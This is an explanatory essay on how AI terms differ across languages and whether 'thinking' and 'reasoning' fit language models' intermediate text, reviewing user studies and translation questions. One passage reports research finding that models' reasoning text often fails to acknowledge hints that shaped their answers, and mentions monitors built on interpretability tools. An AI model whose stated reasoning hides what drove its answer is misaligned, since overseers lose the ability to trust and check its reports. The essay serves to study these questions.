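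Researchers can also correct for differences in how groups use a rating scale by having people rate short descriptions of invented cases as well as their own situation. The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues did this in China and Mexico to study how much say people thought they had in government. In the raw answers, Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents did. The order reversed after the researchers used the invented cases to correct the answers. Researchers studying attitudes to AI could similarly ask everyone to rate the danger of a music recommender and of an armed drone that chooses its own targets.

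### AI terms in other languages

A survey in two languages cannot isolate the effect of one word, even if its scale measures attitudes in exactly the same way in both. Suppose Germans worry less about "künstliche Intelligenz" than Americans do about "artificial intelligence". The difference could come from the term, but it could also come from the rest of the survey's wording or from the respondents' different news, laws and experience with AI, since they were not randomly assigned a language.

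The table compares common terms, with a literal translation where it differs from the English.

| English | German | Spanish | Mandarin | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Künstliche Intelligenz | Inteligencia artificial | Réngōng zhìnéng ("man-made intelligence") | Jinkō chinō ("man-made intelligence") |
| Machine learning | Maschinelles Lernen | Aprendizaje automático ("automatic learning") | Jīqì xuéxí | Kikai gakushū |
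| Hallucination (AI error) | Halluzination | Alucinación | Huànjué ("illusory perception") | Harushinēshon (from English) |
| Computer | Computer, Rechner ("calculator") | Ordenador, computadora | Diànnǎo ("electric brain"), jìsuànjī ("calculating machine") | Konpyūta (from English) |

All four languages describe AI as intelligent and machines as learning, so switching between them doesn't remove the comparison with humans. The terms for "hallucination" differ more. Japanese has an ordinary medical word, "genkaku", but writers often use the borrowed "harushinēshon" for chatbot errors. Readers who know the borrowed word only from articles about AI may not connect it with mental illness, which would weaken one of the main objections to the English term.

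Literal translations can mislead, however. Mandarin speakers who call a computer an "electric brain" presumably don't think it has a mind, just as English speakers don't when they mention a computer's memory.

Languages also differ in their pronouns. AnthroScore treats "he" or "she" as a sign that a writer describes a system as a person. In German, "die KI" (the AI) is grammatically feminine, so the normal pronoun is "sie", which also means "she". In spoken Mandarin, the words for "he", "she" and "it" sound the same. Researchers would need a different measure for either language. An experiment that changes "it" to "she" in English would not work the same way in German.

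### How languages describe accidents

Languages differ in how often speakers mention who caused an accident, and this is a more promising reason to expect different wording effects than the grammar of verbs such as "say". Freire and colleagues suggest that the grammar of Western languages may reinforce anthropomorphism, because these verbs give their subject the role of a speaker. But the linguistic theory they cite applies to languages in general, and Japanese and Mandarin also have verbs for speaking.

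A Spanish speaker can describe an accident as "se rompió el florero", roughly "the vase broke itself", where an English speaker might say "she broke the vase". Caitlin Fausey, Lera Boroditsky and their colleagues showed people videos of deliberate and accidental events. English speakers named the person responsible for accidents more often than Spanish or Japanese speakers did, but all three groups described deliberate acts similarly. English speakers were also better at remembering who had caused the accidents, but no better at remembering who had acted deliberately.

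The groups differed in culture as well as language, so the researchers in the study with Japanese speakers also ran an experiment in which they varied the language people were exposed to. This changed people's memory of who had done what. The result is better evidence that wording can direct attention to the person responsible, but it doesn't show that wording explains the whole difference between the countries.

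These experiments involved people, not AI. If the same habits apply to machines, a Spanish report of an accident might more often say "se borraron los archivos" ("the files got deleted") than "la IA borró los archivos" ("the AI deleted the files"). Readers would then see the AI less as an agent, but the first wording also leaves out the company. It is also uncertain how well the effects of such wording carry over between languages, since the Croatian replication of the napkin-and-candle experiment had mixed results.

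### Animism and robots

Many writers have guessed that animistic traditions make East Asians more comfortable with robots. Animism is the belief that objects, places or other non-human things have a life or spirit. It doesn't always involve anthropomorphism, because someone can believe a river has a spirit without thinking it plans or worries like a human.

Freire and colleagues describe a study in which Spatola and colleagues showed participants examples of people interacting with robots and asked how plausible different interpretations were. The interpretations attributed thought, emotion or a spirit to the robot. Overall, participants' animistic beliefs were related to all three. These beliefs were associated with attributing more thought but not more emotion among East Asian participants, and more emotion but not more thought among Western participants.

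This is evidence against ranking cultures on a single scale of how much they humanize machines. "The robot decided" attributes thought and "the robot was sad" attributes emotion, so people with similar spiritual beliefs might react differently to the two sentences depending on where they live, though Spatola and colleagues did not test this. "East Asian" and "Western" are also broad groups. In Pew's survey, Japan's level of concern about AI was closer to Germany's than to South Korea's.

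### Testing a word in several countries

Most experiments on AI wording tested English speakers in the United States or Britain, and a few were run in Germany and Italy. Comparing them can't show whether language matters, because their texts and questions also differed.

A better design would randomly vary a word within each country and then compare the sizes of the effects. In the model above, a national habit of agreeing with statements raises *a* for both versions of the question, so it cancels out. A difference in *b* would still distort the comparison. If a word raises worry by one point in both countries, but *b* is 0.5 in one and 0.25 in the other, the effect will look twice as large in the first. Researchers would therefore still have to check that *b* is the same in each country, which is one part of measurement invariance.

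Mandarin has an unusually good pair of words for testing wording effects, because "diànnǎo" and "jìsuànjī" both mean "computer" but only "diànnǎo" includes the word for "brain". The comparison would be imperfect because "jìsuànjī" also sounds more technical. In Japanese, researchers could describe the same false answer as "harushinēshon", borrowed from English, or "genkaku", the standard Japanese word for a hallucination. They could also randomly assign bilingual people to take the survey in one language or the other, but this would test the effect of the whole questionnaire's language, not of any single word.

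Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of two countries to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the word's effects there. The seven-country study had about 2,000 per country, so a similar survey could include such a test, but it would probably miss a difference half that size.

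## Are words such as thinking and reasoning wrong for AI, and should they be replaced?

Many chatbots now write a passage before they answer. For a hard math problem, it can run to several pages, with false starts, calculations and remarks such as "wait a minute". Many products label this passage "thinking", and researchers call it a "chain of thought" or "reasoning trace". Developers train models to write it because better answers tend to follow. They typically reward a model for a correct final answer without checking the steps before it.

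DeepSeek's R1 model shows users its full "reasoning" text, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Calling the displayed text "reasoning" implies both that the model reasoned and that this text is its reasoning. A model could reason without the text showing how, just as a person can add up a bill in their head and write down different steps when asked.

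### The objection

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, want researchers to drop both words for this text. Their argument has three premises:

- The text need not reflect how the model reached its answer.
- Words such as "thinking" imply that it does.
- People who see the text therefore trust the answers too much.

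They examine whether the text leads to the answer in a way that a user could follow and rely on, and do not address whether models reason as people do.

The clearest evidence that a model's written steps may not show how it reached its answer comes from an experiment with mazes. Researchers trained models on mazes, their solutions, and records of how A*, a standard search method, had found each solution. The models learned to write a similar record before giving a path. Because A* follows fixed rules, the researchers could check every step. They found only a loose connection between a valid record and a correct path, especially for kinds of maze that were not in the training data.

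They then trained other models on records that belonged to different mazes. These models did as well as the earlier ones, or better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. The text can improve a model's answers even when it describes the wrong maze. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the text works like an addition to the user's prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can make sense of it.

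*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar result for grade-school math. On the hardest problems, 31.6 percent of the correct answers came with invalid steps.

But a model's written steps can be wrong and still accurately report what it relied on. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes validity, whether the steps are correct, from faithfulness, whether the text reflects the information the model relied on. If a student makes two errors that cancel out and writes both down honestly, the work is faithful but invalid. The maze and math results are mostly about validity, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* itself cautions that an invalid text doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

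Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's text acknowledges that the hint influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier acknowledgment rates as low as 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own keyword analysis of models that anyone can download found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of intermediate texts but only 28.6 percent of final answers. A keyword search may count acknowledgments more loosely than the earlier methods did. Still, acknowledgments were much more common in the intermediate text than in the answers, so that text can be a useful, though incomplete, record for people who monitor AI systems.

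The premise about what the words imply is reasonable, based on their ordinary meaning. A heading that reads "Thinking" implies that the text below it is the model's thinking. But Kambhampati and colleagues mostly give examples of researchers, not users, being misled. DeepSeek's team treated the word "aha" in a model's text as a sign of insight. They also retrained the model to stop mixing English and Chinese, and Kambhampati and colleagues say the retraining made its answers less accurate.

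Ordinary users may be less impressed by the full text. In Palod and colleagues' study, people found it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 56.5 percent of cases, compared with 83 percent for an explanation that a different model wrote afterwards, which could not have shown how the first model reached its answer. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 people rated four kinds of text and found R1's full text the hardest to follow.

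### Does seeing the text make people trust AI too much?

Palod and colleagues gave high school graduates eight difficult exam problems in math, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from an AI. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging which ones. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
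|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full intermediate text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw the full intermediate text accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw only the answer, and they accepted more of the correct ones. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that the text persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and they don't support Kambhampati and colleagues' use of the study as evidence of false trust. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 percentage points. Each figure comes from roughly 100 judgments, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 14 points, and a real increase in false trust could have gone undetected.

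A larger experiment provides better evidence for the worry. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. For 20 of the candidates, participants knew how well each had come across in an interview and that the AI lacked this information. They agreed with the AI in 77.3 percent of final decisions when its reasoning was hidden, 81.3 percent when they saw a short version and 81.7 percent when they saw a long one.

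Some of that extra agreement was mistaken. Learning the interview ratings improved the accuracy of people's decisions by 18.2 points when the reasoning was hidden, but by only 15 points when people saw the long version of it. Part of this gap may exist because the displayed reasoning had already helped people a little, so their accuracy was higher before they learned the ratings.

The people who saw no reasoning still saw a spinning icon labelled "AI is thinking". Every group knew that the AI was supposed to be thinking, so the difference of about 4 points came from the reasoning text, not from the label.

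In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people ask a chatbot for help with a bad habit and a difficult feeling. Some saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before each reply. When the panel stressed expertise, ratings of understanding and trust were about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale than with no panel. When it stressed emotional support, the chatbot seemed warmer. Neither panel significantly changed how competent the chatbot seemed. The model wrote its advice from the same instructions in every group, so the displayed "thinking" apparently played no part in producing the advice.

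The panel combined a label, a text and a wait, and the wait may matter by itself. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), people rated a chatbot's answers as less thoughtful after waiting 2 seconds than after waiting 9 or 20, although the delay did not change how they used the chatbot. The text matters too, since the supportive panel made the chatbot seem more emotionally responsive than the expert panel did, with the same label and wait.

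In these studies, seeing the text sometimes affected trust, but the results don't show that the word "thinking" was responsible. To test that, researchers would have to show everyone the same text after the same wait, under the heading "Thinking" for half of them and "Intermediate text" for the rest.

### The case for mental words

When a "computer" was a person who did calculations, calculating was something only a mind did. Hardly anyone now says that a pocket calculator only imitates calculation, because "calculating" has come to mean getting from numbers to a result by a suitable procedure. This is a functional definition, which specifies what a process does regardless of what carries it out.

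"Reasoning" can have a functional definition too. Suppose a system reasons if it combines pieces of information to reach a conclusion that none of them states, and revises it appropriately when the information changes. A model given the information that no trains run on strike days and that Tuesday is a strike day should conclude that no trains run on Tuesday. If the strike moves to Wednesday, the model should instead conclude that no trains run on Wednesday. A researcher can test this without deciding whether the model has a mind.

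Mental words also keep explanations short. A user who reads "The model thinks you mean a river bank" can see why the answer is about mud and how to reword the question. A description of the underlying calculations would be more exact but would not help the user. Freire and colleagues accept such shorthand as long as writers make clear how much they are claiming.

The usual alternative, that a language model "only predicts the next word", can also mislead. Developers also train many models on whether their final answers are correct, so predicting text no longer fully describes their training. A system can also learn a good deal in order to predict well. Freire and colleagues describe a model that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's moves changed.

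A functional definition is useful only if a system can fail to meet it. If "thinking" means putting more effort into harder problems, some models trained on mazes failed to meet the definition. When Kambhampati's group gave a model trained on complex mazes an open space with no walls, it often wrote an extremely long text without finding the path. A user who took the length as a sign of effort would have wrongly concluded that the problem was hard.

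Writers may also switch between definitions of a word, as in the glosslighting that LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni describe. Their abstract, reprinted by Language Log, lists "chain-of-thought" among the ambiguous terms. A company that defends "reasoning" as a technical term should not advertise its product as reasoning like a doctor.

### A proof without a thinker?

It is now hard to maintain that language models cannot reason in the functional sense. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes a five-page paper that Anthropic posted on December 2, signed by its model Claude. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Roughly, this asks whether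 every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite space keeps some smaller part of it in place. The paper settles the problem with a counterexample, proving that the answer is no. The article reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Reaching a new and correct conclusion of this kind counts as reasoning under the functional definition, and someone told only that the system predicts words probably would not have expected it. But Kambhampati and colleagues could accept the proof, which is the model's final answer, and still deny that the intermediate text shows how the model found the proof.

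Research on models' internal activity may help to settle that question. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that translating this activity into text is proving tractable, and that the company already runs monitors based on such tools. If the tools work well, researchers could compare what a model writes with a separate account of what happens inside it. They would also have a better reason to use some mental words, because they could check whether a model that seems to be "planning" has a plan. But the translation could be wrong, and Lindsey cautions that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

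None of this is evidence of conscious thought. A proof checker tests whether each line follows from the ones before, so it would pass the same proof from a mathematician or from a program that felt nothing. Freire and colleagues also assess reasoning and consciousness separately. "Reasoning" is easier to limit to performance than "thinking", which in everyday use also means having something on one's mind. "The model thought for 40 seconds" therefore suggests more than "the model reasoned its way to a proof", and "the model wrote intermediate text for 40 seconds" avoids the problem.

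### Accuracy and influence

A writer may want to replace a word for accuracy, because it states something false or unsupported. This reason applies whether or not the word affects readers, just as a newspaper should correct a wrong date even if nobody would have acted on it. A writer may also want to replace a word for its influence, because it leads people to trust, blame or fear a system too much. That claim requires evidence about how the word affects people.

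The heading "Thinking" above a chatbot's intermediate text can be criticized as inaccurate because the text often leaves out what influenced the answer. A summary of that text is even further removed from how the chatbot produced the answer. The argument that the heading influences readers is much weaker, because nobody seems to have tested the heading by itself, and human verbs made little or no difference to readers' opinions in Hou and colleagues' experiment.

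Even a label that changes opinions may not change behavior. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, the warning about flattery had only a limited effect on how much the system's advice swayed people. Changing what the system shows people may work better than changing the words used for it. In Palod and colleagues' study, the group that read arguments for and against each answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, though the 7-point drop is within the margin of error.

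Accuracy is a good enough reason to replace a word such as "thinking" in a product heading, even if the heading becomes slightly longer. A rule that made every article about AI longer and harder to follow would also need evidence that readers benefit.

### Proposed replacements

Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender base their rewriting advice on a "functionality-first principle", which Making Science Public summarizes as describing what people can do with a system, not what capabilities it supposedly has. They suggest replacing "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", "chatbot" with "conversation simulator", and "the model learns" with "the algorithm performs calculations".

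Some of these replacements lose information. "Performs calculations" also describes a spreadsheet, whereas "learns" conveys that the system's later output depends on examples. "Adjusts its settings to fit the examples" would keep that meaning without the human verb. Readers may also not realize from "probabilistic automation" that an article is about AI. In Inie's earlier experiment, one participant did not recognize a product as AI from a similar description.

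Bender and Inie also recommend writing what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", since "good at" suggests that it has skills. The online-learning researcher Stephen Downes replies that this seems like a small difference. He has a point, and "good at" makes a claim that someone can test. Bender and Inie's advice to ask who is using the model, and for what, is more useful because the answer has to name people. They admit that such rewording may feel awkward at first, but expect people to get used to it.

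Removing human words doesn't make a sentence neutral. "Tool" is already one of the least human words available, but Glessmer plans to write "AI products" instead of "AI tools" to remind readers that companies sell these systems for profit.

The most convincing proposals are for laws and contracts. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, recommends describing what systems do with verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", and keeping "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal or material effects. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a law could state that a particular contractor uses a face-matching algorithm, who developed it, on which data and with what thresholds. A contract that requires a system to "see an apple" is less useful than one that sets the image conditions and the acceptable error rate.

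These reasons mainly concern accuracy. An official enforcing a rule needs to know who must do what, regardless of how the wording affects public opinion. But two of the recommendations need care. Brookings also approves of "detect", which normally implies success, so "the system detected fraud" means that there was fraud, while "flagged" does not imply this. And if an agency's software rejects applications automatically, "the agency decided" correctly identifies who is responsible but may suggest that an official considered the case.

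Freire and colleagues prefer wording that describes the specific capacities a system has demonstrated. They cite the suggestion to replace "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains that answer". The replacement avoids a claim about the system's inner state, but it no longer distinguishes a lucky guess from a reliable result. If the system's results have been counted, a statement such as "the system answered correctly in 19 of 20 attempts" would be better.

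### One sentence, rewritten three ways

Suppose a city uses a language model from a company called Acme to sort claims for housing benefit. In tests, the model classified 94 percent of claims correctly. It writes intermediate text for 40 seconds, then classifies Maria Lopez's claim as ineligible. The city sends her a refusal that no official has checked. A newspaper reports, "After thinking for 40 seconds, the AI decided to refuse Maria Lopez's claim for housing benefit." This sentence doesn't name the city or Acme, and it attributes the city's decision to the software.

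The versions below follow the functionality-first principle, the Brookings proposals and capacity-specific wording, in that order.

| Rewritten sentence | Words | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The city used a text-generating program to sort claims for housing benefit, and the output for Maria Lopez's claim was 'ineligible'." | 21 | Removes "thinking" and "decided"; names the city as the user | Leaves out the refusal and Acme |
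| "The city refused Maria Lopez's claim for housing benefit after software from Acme classified it as ineligible and no official checked the result." | 23 | States who refused the claim, who supplied the software and what nobody did | Gives no idea how reliable the software is |
| "A language model that classifies 94 percent of test claims correctly generated text for 40 seconds, then classified Maria Lopez's claim for housing benefit as ineligible." | 26 | Gives the test result; describes the 40 seconds accurately | Leaves out the refusal, the city and Acme |

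The Brookings version suits a newspaper best, because the refusal is the news and the city is responsible for it. It is seven words longer than the original, mostly because it mentions Acme and the missing check, which readers would want to know about. A second sentence could add that the software misclassified about one in 17 test claims. The newspaper can leave out the 40 seconds, since they don't show how carefully anyone considered the claim.
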